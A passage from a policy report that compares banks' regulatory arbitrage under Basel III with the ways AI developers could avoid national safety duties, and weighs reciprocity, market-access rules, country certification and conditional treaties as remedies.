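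The competition argument is fair for trading, but the EU's conduct suggests that it doesn't extend much further. The rest of the package took effect in the EU on 1 January 2025, although the United States had not adopted it. Stricter rules on home loans put European banks at much less of a disadvantage, because a family in Lyon is unlikely to get its mortgage from a bank in Ohio. The trading book rules were both the hardest to meet and the easiest to escape, but the EU gave competition as its reason for each postponement. This suggests that one jurisdiction can go first where customers are unlikely to switch to foreign firms.

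The defence also weakens as the wait gets longer. One year of delay does little damage, particularly because supervisors had already tightened the trading rules at the end of 2011. But the Commission has now found reasons for delay or relief three times, and the full requirement will reach European banks no sooner than 21 years after the crisis that prompted it.

Japan applied the whole package to its internationally active banks at the end of March 2024, a year later than planned but almost three years before the EU's current date for the trading book rules. Its banks had to pay for new systems and meet the new requirements while their largest foreign competitors were still using the old ones. They also adopted the rules when the data services were least developed. Because Japan acted before the others had finished negotiating, its banks prepared for the 2019 text, while European and American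 competitors can expect softer versions.

In return, Japanese banks had a firm date to work towards. European banks had to plan for 2025, then 2026, then 2027, and American banks had nothing to plan for. Listing the disadvantages of going first doesn't establish that Japanese banks lost much business. Their head start over the EU will have lasted less than three years if the European rules begin on time, and clients could take longer than that to move.

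### What peer review could do

The Basel Committee has monitored its members since before this package existed. It publishes a dashboard showing which members have adopted each rule, and review teams compare each member's rules with the agreed text. Between 2012 and 2016 they covered every member's risk-based capital rules, and later they covered liquidity and limits on large loans. Some countries corrected their rules during the reviews, so the programme has had some effect on details.

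The Basel Committee's reviews have had much less influence on large members with strong reasons to differ. In December 2014 reviewers rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. Ten years later, EU law still exempted derivatives with non-financial companies, one of the departures the reviewers had criticised. The Committee cannot fine anyone or exclude a country's banks from foreign markets.

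Joint declarations did not keep members on schedule either. On 12 May 2025 the governors and heads of supervision unanimously reaffirmed that they expected members to apply the rules in full and as soon as possible. The Commission announced its second postponement a month later. The governors repeated their expectation on 9 March 2026, and ten days later the American regulators published a proposal that included neither the trading floor nor a start date.

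Reviewers also assess only rules that exist, so a member that hasn't adopted a rule can look late on the dashboard but can't get a bad grade for the rule's content. The Basel Committee began reviewing the final reforms only in 2025 and will report in two sets. Japan's reports are due in late 2026 and late 2027, and those for the EU and the United States are due in spring 2027 and spring 2029. When the last reports appear, European banks will have less than a year of relief left.

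## Whether banks moved business to countries with laxer rules

The European Commission postponed the trading book rules because it expected clients to leave European banks for banks in countries without those rules. It was predicting regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or restructuring an activity so that laxer rules apply to it, without changing its substance. Economists have looked for arbitrage in cross-border loans and in where banks set up companies, using data that end by 2014. They found that some business moves, mostly in small amounts, and that a rule drives away more business when some lenders in the same market don't have to follow it.

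### Lending and subsidiaries in laxer countries

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, used Bank for International Settlements data on what borrowers in 120 countries owed to banks from 26 countries. For each pair of countries, they calculated how much the debt grew each year from 1996 to 2007, then related that growth to how strict bank rules were in both countries.

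Money tended to flow from stricter countries to laxer ones. For the average pair of countries, the debt owed by borrowers in one to banks in the other grew by 2.9% a year. Growth was about 1.05 percentage points faster when the banks' home country had capital rules that were stricter by one standard deviation (a typical difference between countries), which would make the debt about 11% larger after ten years. It was 0.77 points slower when the borrowers' country was stricter by the same amount. The results were similar for limits on the kinds of business banks may do and for the powers of supervisors.

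Lax rules alone did not attract much money, however. Their effects were much stronger where the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. Creditor rights also mattered more than bank rules. A one-standard-deviation increase in creditor rights was associated with 6 points of extra growth in lending to a country, compared with 2.6 points for going from the strictest limits on banks' activities to the laxest.

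A country might also change its rules because money is already leaving. To deal with this, Houston and colleagues predicted how strict each country's rules were from features such as its latitude, its ethnic diversity and how long it had been independent, and got similar results. This works only if features like latitude affect bank lending only through regulation and the other factors in the model, which is hard to check.

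Banks also tended to put subsidiaries in countries with laxer rules. Frame, Mihov and Sanz (2020), in *Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of U.S. Banking Organizations*, followed 135 American banking groups and their 8,194 foreign subsidiaries from 1995 to 2013. The average chance that a group had a subsidiary in a given country was 7.0%. It was 1.2 percentage points higher, an increase of about a sixth, if the country's regulation was one standard deviation weaker. Limits on banks' activities mattered most (1.2 points) and capital rules least (0.5).

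A subsidiary is a separate company that follows the rules of the country where it operates, while a branch is part of its parent bank and mainly follows the parent's home rules. Frame and colleagues found only a weak link between lax rules and the location of American banks' branches, and Great Britain alone accounted for it. This supports the regulatory explanation, because a bank that simply liked doing business in lax countries would have opened branches there too. But regulation was clearly not the only motive, since the groups had 198 subsidiaries in Mauritius, an offshore financial centre that is stricter than most countries by the study's own measure.

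Some of the risk came back to the United States. Groups whose subsidiaries were in countries with regulation weaker by one standard deviation had a value at risk 11.8% higher than average, and added 9.8% more than average to the risk of the American financial system. Most of this extra risk came from groups with poor risk management.

Banks can also stay in the same countries and take more risk in the laxer ones. *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2011) covers 155 banks and 9,617 firms in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, where foreign banks dominate lending. It compares towns in the same country whose banks had parents in different home countries, such as Austria and Belgium. If the parents faced tight limits on their activities at home, a local firm without audited accounts was 6.9% less likely to be refused credit than if the limits were loose.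 The limits made no difference for firms with audited accounts. Banks whose home rules protected them from competitors were more careful abroad, perhaps because they had more to lose.

The result for capital rules was weaker. Strict capital rules at home led to looser lending abroad only where home supervision was poor, and the effect was statistically significant under just one of three ways of matching firms with banks. In the abstract of the published version, Ongena and colleagues write that capital requirements mattered "to a lesser degree". They could not observe which bank had refused which firm, so they assumed that firms dealt with banks that had branches in their town.

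These three studies take most of their measures of regulation from the same series of surveys, in which regulators described their own rules, so the studies are not fully independent confirmation of one another. The score for capital measures how strictly a country defines and verifies capital, not the ratio that banks must meet.

### A dollar estimate

Berrospide, Correa and colleagues (2016), in *International Banking and Cross-border Effects of Regulation*, studied the effects of specific rule changes, using a database covering 64 countries and quarterly reports from 2000 to 2013 for 59 American banks with large foreign business. When other countries raised capital requirements, the American banks that did most business there increased their total lending faster than the rest. If every country in which a bank operated had tightened at once, its lending growth would have risen by 3.6 percentage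 points. In the average quarter, the actual effect was 0.1 points.

Berrospide and colleagues applied this average response to every capital change in the period and estimated $249 billion of extra lending in the United States and third countries. The largest part, $119 billion, came from early 2012, when 28 countries brought in either Basel III or Basel 2.5, the tougher trading requirements that had been due at the end of 2011. That was about 2.4% of the banks' lending. Berrospide and colleagues describe the dollar figures as rough and most of the spillovers they found as small.

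Banks' lending in the countries that tightened their rules did not change significantly, though it should have fallen if banks had moved lending out of those countries. The $249 billion may therefore include lending that had little to do with foreign rules, such as lending by banks that were shifting towards the United States for other reasons.

### When stricter rules reduced lending abroad

British data suggest that banks expand their foreign lending more slowly when their capital requirements rise, whereas banks escaping strict rules would lend more abroad. Before the financial crisis, the UK regulator set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23%. Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues (2014), in *The international transmission of bank capital requirements*, studied 97 of these banks from 1999 to 2006. They compared banks lending to the same country in the same quarter,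 so that a change in that country's demand for loans would affect all of them alike. When a bank's requirement rose by one percentage point, growth in its foreign lending fell by 5.5 points over a year.

Earlier studies found that British banks cut lending at home by a similar amount, between 5.7% and 7.6%. Abroad, the banks in the 2014 study mostly avoided cutting lending to the countries that mattered most to them. They mainly cut loans to other banks, which are often short-term and easy to stop renewing. The study found no significant cut in direct lending to firms and households.

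The regulator probably did not raise a bank's requirement because of its foreign lending, since it judged banks more on their management systems than on their loans. The study is therefore good evidence of cause and effect. However, it covers only loans made from the UK, so it would miss any loans that a banking group replaced through a subsidiary elsewhere.

Forbes, Reinhardt and Wieladek (2016) also used British bank data in *The Spillovers, Interactions, and (Un)Intended Consequences of Monetary and Regulatory Policies* and found that higher capital requirements tended to reduce international lending. The American study similarly found that, after the United States adopted Basel 2.5 in January 2013, the growth of foreign lending at the largest American banks fell by about 5.5 points relative to smaller banks, though the data cover only the first nine months. Ichiue and Lambert (2016) attributed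 about half of the fall in foreign lending after 2007 to tighter rules.

Tighter rules abroad may have little effect on borrowers in a large financial centre. *International Banking and Cross-Border Effects of Regulation* (2017), a British study with almost the same title as the American one, found that banks did not significantly cut lending to the UK when a foreign authority tightened its rules. This is consistent with banks protecting their most important markets.

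### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which part of a bank a rule covers. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital and must hold capital equal to 10% of its loans, so it can lend €100 billion. If its home regulator raises the requirement to 11% on all its loans, wherever the borrowers live, the bank can lend only about €91 billion. Lending to foreigners instead of locals does not avoid the limit, so the bank has to raise capital or cut lending, and foreign loans are often the easiest to cut. The British banks were in a similar position.

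Now suppose that only the country hosting one of the bank's subsidiaries raises its requirement to 11%. The subsidiary has €1 billion of capital and €10 billion of loans. If it keeps all its capital there, it can lend about €9.1 billion. If it cuts its loans to €5 billion, it needs only €0.55 billion of capital, and the other €0.45 billion can support €4.5 billion of loans in a country that still requires 10%. The group then lends €9.5 billion. In this case the group can lend more by moving business, as the American study of foreign tightening and the study of subsidiaries both suggest.

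The studies also cover different periods. Houston and colleagues' data end in 2007, after a long boom in which banks were looking for places to expand. After the crisis, many countries tightened their rules together while banks were repairing their losses, so banks had less to lend and fewer countries with lax rules to lend in.

Finally, some studies measure how strict rules are, and others measure changes in them. The surveys record each country's strictness every few years, so the studies by Houston and colleagues and by Frame and colleagues mostly show where banks settle when differences last. The British study of 97 banks covers the first year after a change, when a bank short of capital has to adjust quickly. According to that study, better-capitalised banks may later find it easier to raise money, which would reduce the initial cut in lending. A bank could lend less abroad in the first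 year and still put more of its business in laxer countries over ten years.

### Why some rules leak and others do not

A rule "leaks" when the activity it restricts continues with firms that don't have to follow it. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2015), in *Regulatory arbitrage in action*, compared capital requirements, which apply to the lender, with lending standards, which apply to the loan, such as a cap on mortgages at 80% of the value of the house. They collected changes to both in 70 countries from 1990 to 2014 and looked at how much households and firms then borrowed from foreign banks.

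Borrowing from foreign banks grew faster after a country raised capital requirements, but not after it tightened lending standards, probably because the two kinds of rule apply to different lenders. Loosening capital requirements had no significant effect. Countries often tighten rules during a credit boom, when people borrow more from all lenders, so the study controlled for the growth of domestic credit.

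| Lender | Do the country's capital rules apply? | Do its lending standards apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic bank | Yes | Yes |
| Local subsidiary of a foreign bank | Yes | Yes |
| Local branch of a foreign bank | No, its home country's rules do | Usually |
| Foreign bank lending from abroad | No, its home country's rules do | Usually |

When lending standards tighten, a borrower who can't get a 90% mortgage from a domestic bank can't get one from a foreign branch either. But when capital requirements rise, the lenders in the last two rows gain a cost advantage over the others. In line with this, Reinhardt and Sowerbutts found larger leaks in countries where foreign banks operate mainly through branches. Foreign banks lend more in the country that tightens because their loans escape the tighter rule. This is consistent with the finding that money flows towards lax countries, since the banks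 are responding to the same incentive.

The UK regulator could set requirements for domestic banks and foreign subsidiaries, but not for foreign branches. In *Does macro-pru leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek found that when the regulated banks cut their lending by 1%, the average foreign branch raised its lending by about 0.3%. This offset about a third of the fall in lending growth. If that share stayed the same, a regulator would have to cut regulated banks' lending growth by 3 percentage points to reduce overall lending growth by 2.

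Tighter lending standards can also move lending elsewhere. Berrospide and colleagues found that when foreign countries tightened limits on the size of mortgages, their banks lent more in the United States. Lending grew by 2.2 percentage points more at the banks' American subsidiaries and 2.7 percentage points more at their branches, but the total over ten years was only $15 billion. Borrowers can also turn to lenders that are not banks. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts cite a study in which limits on lending caused the strongest shift to such lenders. So the effect of a rule that covers all banks still depends on how the law defines a bank.

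Whether it matters that business moves abroad depends on the purpose of the rule. If a regulator raises capital requirements to stop households from borrowing too much, loans from foreign branches defeat the purpose. If the aim is to make domestic banks safer, the rule still works when those banks lose customers. The Commission's case for delaying the trading book rules was that European banks would lose business, which does not show that the rules would have failed to protect them.

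### Reciprocity

A country could make foreign banks operate through subsidiaries, but that would not cover loans made directly from abroad. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, conclude that stopping arbitrage through foreign branches requires international cooperation. Basel III provides for such cooperation on the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra capital requirement that a country raises when credit is growing dangerously fast and lowers later so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Under this arrangement, called reciprocity, other countries' regulators apply the buffer to their own banks' loans in that country.

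Suppose country A sets a buffer of 2%. A bank from country B has €20 billion of risk-weighted loans to borrowers in A, made through a branch, and €80 billion in countries with no buffer.

1. A's regulator applies the buffer to its own banks and to local subsidiaries of foreign banks. They need €2 of extra capital for every €100 of risk-weighted loans in A.
2. A's regulator has no power over the capital of B's bank. Without reciprocity, the branch needs no extra capital and can undercut the local banks.
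3. Under reciprocity, B's regulator applies the same 2% to the bank's €20 billion of loans in A. The bank needs another €0.4 billion, and the branch loses its advantage.
4. The bank's other €80 billion of loans are unaffected, so its total requirement rises by only 0.4% of its risk-weighted assets.
5. When A lowers the buffer, the rate on the €20 billion falls as well.

The obligation applies only up to 2.5%. If A set a buffer of 3%, B's bank would keep an advantage of half a percentage point unless B's regulator chose to match the full 3%.

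Country B's banks lose a small advantage, and in return B's own buffer will work when it needs one. B doesn't have to judge whether A's credit boom is dangerous or adopt a buffer at home. Reciprocity therefore makes it less risky for a country to act alone, at least for business inside its own borders. It doesn't help a bank from A that competes in B or in a third country, because A's buffer does not apply to loans there.

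EU law has required member states to match one another's capital buffers automatically since 2016. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts argue for automatic matching because business shifts elsewhere soon after a country tightens its rules, so negotiations begun at that point would come too late. When they wrote in 2016, no international agreement required countries to match any other rule of this kind, although their results suggested that other capital requirements also cause business to shift.

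### Strictness and timing

These studies mostly compare stricter countries with laxer ones, and none was designed to measure what a country loses by adopting a rule a year or two before others. Houston and colleagues got much the same results when they shifted the dates of changes in their survey scores a year earlier or later. This makes their main finding more credible, but it also means their method can hardly detect the effect of adopting a rule one year early.

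The $119 billion estimate for 2012 comes closest to testing the effect of timing, because the United States adopted Basel 2.5 a year after the 28 countries acted. But it measures how American banks responded to rules on their business abroad, not how many foreign clients switched to American banks during that year. It also concerns lending, and none of these studies measures trading in derivatives and securities, which the Commission was worried about.

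The results suggest that a short gap between countries' rules would affect lending more than where banks set up subsidiaries. American banks' lending rose in the same quarter as the foreign tightening, and borrowers turned to foreign banks soon after a capital requirement went up. Setting up a subsidiary takes longer and makes sense only if the difference in rules will last. A country that adopts a rule early, while others have firm dates for the same rule, should therefore risk losing less business than one that plans to stay stricter permanently. If the other countries keep postponing, as they did with the trading book rules, firms have more reason to treat the difference as permanent.

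When a government decides which duties to impose first, whom a duty covers matters as well as how strict it is. A duty on everyone who sells in the country can come first with little risk that foreign firms will undercut domestic ones there. There is a stronger case for delaying a duty that covers only firms based in the country until partners join or a reciprocity agreement is ready. But the British estimate implies that about two-thirds of the effect would survive without any agreement, so a government that waits should weigh the third it might lose against the protection it gives up by waiting.

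## How AI developers could use differences between jurisdictions

An AI developer has more ways to avoid a national rule than a bank or its borrowers have. It can register, train models or rent computing power in another country. It can also use a model internally without releasing it, withhold a release from countries with strict rules, or publish the weights so that anyone can run the model without buying it.

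Developers make these moves for different reasons. A company might want to avoid a safety duty, such as outside evaluation, or an export control, which limits what foreign companies can buy or use. Or it might want cheaper computing power or more customers, and would do the same if neither rule existed. The export-control cases show what companies can do when they have a strong motive, but not that a safety duty would give them one.

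| What the developer changes | Duties it could escape | To avoid a safety duty | For other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Those on companies based in the country | Unlikely | Plausible, to get around export controls |
| Training site | Those on training | Plausible but slow | Plausible, for cheap power |
| Rented computing power | Those on training | Plausible | Observed, to get around export controls |
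| Internal use before release | Those that start at release | Plausible and hard to detect | Observed, as ordinary research |
| Place and date of release | Those on sale | Plausible | Observed, because of data protection and competition law |
| Downloadable weights | Those on the seller | Plausible | Observed, as ordinary competition |

### Moving the company or its training

An AI developer would gain little by moving its legal headquarters to escape a law like the EU's AI Act, which covers companies that sell AI in the EU wherever they are based. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which looks at how companies might avoid the Act, some commentators see its scope rules as an attempt "to eliminate opportunities for regulatory arbitrage". The developer would also still need its engineers, investors and customers, most of whom would stay where they were.

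Moving the training would be more useful, but large sites take years to build. In 2024 Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much power as a city of a million people uses. If a company started building such a site abroad to escape a duty, the other country might adopt the same duty before the site was finished. Renting part of an existing data centre is much faster, and Chinese labs have shown that it works.

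Since October 2022 the United States has tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. These limits mainly covered shipments, so a data centre in another country could buy Nvidia chips and rent time on them to a Chinese lab over the internet. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for this. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits through data centres in third countries.

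The rule depends on who the customer is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that operate as one are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

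At least one lab seems to depend heavily on overseas computing power. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

This is avoidance of an export control, and it may have been legal. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable. The case matters for safety duties because only the computation moved, while the companies and their engineers could stay in China. The United States took four years to go from its first controls on shipments to this rule on remote use. A country that imposed an evaluation duty only on models trained on its own territory would leave a similar gap.

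The country could copy the American solution and cover every model that its own companies train anywhere. Companies could then no longer avoid the rule by renting abroad, but they would have a reason to move their legal seat, and the rule would not cover their foreign rivals. Few countries could enforce it the way the United States can, because few others control a product that every data centre needs.

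### Using a model without releasing it

A company can avoid a duty that starts at release, without relocating any operations, by keeping the model for its own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how four frameworks treat internal use. They note that internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access, for example to a company's code or the systems that launch training runs.

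The California and New York laws both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Large developers must still cover internal use in their safety frameworks and send the state a confidential summary of the risks every quarter. They must also review those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that term. New York's law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so a developer could avoid it for an unreleased model by training and using the model elsewhere.

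Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably covers internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But under the code of practice, developers must submit a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model used only inside the company, regulators would mostly see a general description of the company's procedures. A US federal bill from September 2025 would have let the government demand a developer's code and model weights, but its ban on release would not have affected a company that never released the model.

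Companies use models internally because it speeds up their research, and there is no good evidence that any of them has delayed a release to avoid a safety duty. Such a case would be hard to spot, though, because regulators learn about an internal model mostly from the company itself, whereas users, reviewers and competitors notice the faults of a public one.

### Delaying or withholding a release

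The best evidence on how developers react to stricter rules concerns release dates. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% of the releases came late or not at all to the EU, and 7% to the UK. GovAI counts 68 such cases and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

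The regulation was mostly data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release, but the dataset covers only ten months of the Act's duties for general-purpose models and ends before the fines began.

Some delays were long. Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, and Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. But the UK never waited for the model ranked highest on a leading index of capabilities, and the EU waited only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. Software developers in the EU could use that model from the first day. Delays also became rarer, with none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

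The UK's data protection law is broadly similar to the EU's, but GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, some of the delay under strict rules comes from uncertainty, which a regulator can reduce by publishing clear guidance before a duty starts. This supports the readiness-first approach, though it is as much a reason to publish guidance earlier as to start duties later.

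Companies' explanations for their delays are not always reliable. In June 2026 Apple said it would not offer its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU at launch, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access. It said the European Commission's reading of the law would force it to give any virtual assistant access to users' data without essential protections. A Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the law prohibited the launch and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, many European policymakers believe that companies slow their launches to make a political point. GovAI had to judge causes from public sources, so it may have attributed some such delays to regulation.

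None of these companies evaded a rule, because a developer that keeps a product out of the EU is complying with EU law, but Europeans who wanted the product cannot get it. Export controls imposed by the developer's own country can have the same effect. In June 2026 the US government used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than European regulation does.

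### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights can reach users in a country with strict rules without selling them anything. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on this, which The Record covered in "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen". The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

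This is ordinary competition. The chairs say companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. But it could weaken an early safety duty, because if evaluations delayed American models or made them more expensive, more customers might switch to models whose developers had done no evaluations. A law can treat publishing weights as a release, but a foreign developer with no office or paying customers in the country has little reason to obey, so the government would have to act against the users instead. The chairs recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years.

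### Which duties leak

Whether a developer can avoid a duty by moving work abroad depends mostly on what triggers the duty. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models while they are running, points out that a national regulator has direct authority only over companies and users inside its territory. Foreign developers are bound only when they sell or operate there. A developer can therefore avoid a duty triggered by training or internal use within the country by moving that work elsewhere, but a duty triggered by sale in a large market applies wherever the developer trains.

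Legislators can often choose whether a requirement covers only activity in their territory or also what developers who sell there do abroad. If a country requires strong security only for weights stored on its territory, a developer could keep them on servers abroad. The country could instead ban sales of a model unless the developer protects its weights everywhere. It could also require sellers to report incidents in other countries. The wording matters most for weight security and the control of internal use, because these concern what happens inside a company before it sells anything. A risk-first legislator would want both requirements early.

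In an example with invented numbers, country A requires outside evaluation two years before country B does. A developer based in A produces one new model a year. Each model adds $30 million a month to its profits from A and $60 million a month to its profits from B. The evaluation costs $10 million and takes two months. Training in a rented data centre in B would cost an extra $50 million per model.

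If A applies the duty to models trained there, the developer can't release such a model anywhere until the evaluation is finished. If A applies it to models sold there, the developer can't offer an unevaluated model in A, wherever it trained the model. The table gives the cost of each option per model, in millions of dollars.

| Developer's choice | Duty on training in A | Duty on sale in A |
|---|---|---|
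| Train in A, release everywhere after the evaluation | 190 | 190 |
| Train in A, release in B two months before A | Not allowed | 70 |
| Train in B, release everywhere at once | 50 | Not allowed |
| Train in A, sell only in B that year | 490 | 360 |

If the duty applies to training, the developer's cheapest choice is to train in B. A then gets no evaluations for two years, loses the data-centre business and still has the unevaluated models on its market. If the duty applies to sale, the cheapest choice is to release in A two months later than in B. A then gets two evaluations, which cost the developer $140 million in total.

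The duty on sale still leaves A partly exposed. For two months each year, people in B can use a model that nobody outside the company has evaluated, and some of them might use it to attack computers in A. The developer can also use the model internally for as long as it likes before either release.

Most of the developer's cost comes from the wait. If outsiders could finish an evaluation in less than about 13 days, a duty on training would cost less than the $50 million for moving to B, and the developer would stay. A country that trains enough evaluators before the duty starts can therefore keep some training from moving elsewhere, which is a good reason to use the readiness-first order for duties attached to a place. A duty on sale depends less on how quickly evaluations are done, but it works only in a large market. In a country where the model added less than $1 million a month in profit,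 ten months of profit wouldn't cover the evaluation, and the developer would not sell there.

### Is the fear overstated?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards countries with minimal oversight, and argues that such fears are exaggerated. One reason is that the countries developers would supposedly move to may not be lax. Some analysts in China worry that its rules for generative AI could slow Chinese companies more than Western ones. Those rules mostly concern content, however, so they are weak evidence of whether a developer could avoid an evaluation for dangerous capabilities by training elsewhere.

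The broader argument is that companies can't easily move their customers, skilled staff and capital, which they depend on most. The evidence supports this for customers. Developers have nearly always entered the EU market eventually, and with shorter delays over time, despite complaining loudly about its data protection rules. A duty that applies to sales in a market that large is unlikely to drive them away.

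Staff and capital are weaker barriers to moving AI development abroad than they seem. Researchers may not want to move to another country, but the Chinese labs did not need them to. A developer can also rent a data centre abroad instead of building one. The fear that developers will move to avoid regulation is therefore probably overstated for duties that apply to selling a model, and more reasonable for duties that apply to training one.

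There seems to be no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or training abroad to avoid a safety duty. This is weak evidence that none would, because the duties so far have been light. The California and New York laws mostly require documents and reports, which cost far less than a move. A duty that delayed every model by two months would be a much better test.

Regulators can also delay a duty because they fear arbitrage, even if no company moves, as the EU did with its trading book rules. A developer may be able to cause a similar delay by threatening to train abroad.

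### Rules that depend on market access

The simplest remedy is to make safety requirements apply wherever a model is sold. This would not cover models that a company only uses internally, and small countries have little power to insist on it. Some customers will also get around it. Fortune (2025) reported that Europeans increasingly used virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, to reach AI tools that companies had withheld from Europe.

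A law can cover somewhat more foreign companies if it applies to those whose systems could cause harm in the country, as well as those that sell there. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, summarise a meeting of experts on a bill the British government was then preparing. They suggest covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK, even if they don't sell there. This would give the government a legal basis for acting in an emergency, but the government would still need a way to make a foreign company comply. They therefore suggest using the clause only as a backstop and otherwise relying on assurances from foreign regulators.

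Relying on foreign regulators in this way leads to mutual recognition, in which countries accept one another's evaluations. In the example, B could accept A's evaluation and save the developer a second fee, and a small country could benefit from an evaluation without paying for it. Secrecy is another reason for mutual recognition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points to research suggesting that national AI safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country. However, developers could choose the most lenient evaluator. Unlike reciprocity between bank regulators, mutual recognition makes each country rely on its partners' standards, so one partner with weak standards can undermine those of all the others.

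### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a four-part scheme that deals with weak partners by certifying countries rather than companies.

1. Governments agree on minimum standards, and each one writes them into its own law.
2. A new International AI Organization checks whether each country's law meets the standards and whether its authorities can enforce it.
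3. Certified countries refuse to import or sell AI products if any part of the supply chain is in an uncertified country.
4. They can also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

After a notice period, a country would have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. This is meant to stop countries from waiting for one another, because a country that waited would lose access to the others' markets instead of gaining business.

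Aviation works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international safety standards, and it can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its authority doesn't. Trager and colleagues also cite a study finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects.

Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. An aircraft has to land at an airport, while a model's answers arrive over an ordinary internet connection. Supply chains would also be hard to trace. If a coding tool from California runs on a Chinese model with downloadable weights, officials would have to find out which model it uses and perhaps ban an American product. Governments might also use inspections to learn companies' secrets, so under the proposal national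 regulators would deal with the companies and the new organisation would assess only the regulators. The certificate would then depend heavily on what each regulator chooses to show.

Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. More than three years later, the organisation does not exist. Trager and colleagues also suggest starting with a small group of countries, which would be quicker and let a government impose a duty early without acting alone. But the import ban would be weak until the group included most of the large markets.

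Belfield would rely more on controlling chips. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. He argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear technology, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The agreement would also limit renting chips abroad, because a data centre in an uncertified country couldn't buy them to rent out. It would not stop a country that can make good enough chips itself.

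### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements and drafted their own. Their treaty would set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which developers could exceed only if they accepted audits of their models, security and management. National AI safety institutes would test the models during development. The treaty is conditional because governments would have to pause the work only if the institutes found the risk unacceptable.

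Audits, cloud reporting and inspections would close several of the gaps left by a duty on sale. The audits would begin before release, so they would cover internal use. Cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities and report how much computing power they use, so developers could no longer hide a training run by renting computing power abroad. Inspectors could also use customs records, satellite images and electricity use to look for unreported data centres.

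The proposals in the review set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a 10,000-fold range. Even the highest is below the 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so any of them would cover every frontier developer and many others. The power to pause would also depend on immature tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. If two institutes disagreed about a model, each might suspect the other of protecting its own country's companies.

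Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would work only if both the United States and China joined. Other researchers think neither a treaty nor a new institution is feasible soon, and would rather strengthen existing voluntary codes and networks. Coordination also has costs, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reduced experimentation among them. If every country adopted the same duties in the same order, nobody could compare the results of different sequences.

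One compromise is a framework convention, a treaty in which countries first accept general obligations and later add detailed protocols. This sequences duties internationally, with the same risk that countries never agree to the difficult parts. Scholefield and colleagues report advice that the convention should list the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each.

They also accept that their treaty may need a change in how the public and politicians see the risk, which might come only after AI has caused serious harm. In the meantime, they recommend steps one country can take alone, such as security audits, customer checks by cloud companies and compulsory incident reports. The reports matter partly because they could persuade governments to accept the rest.
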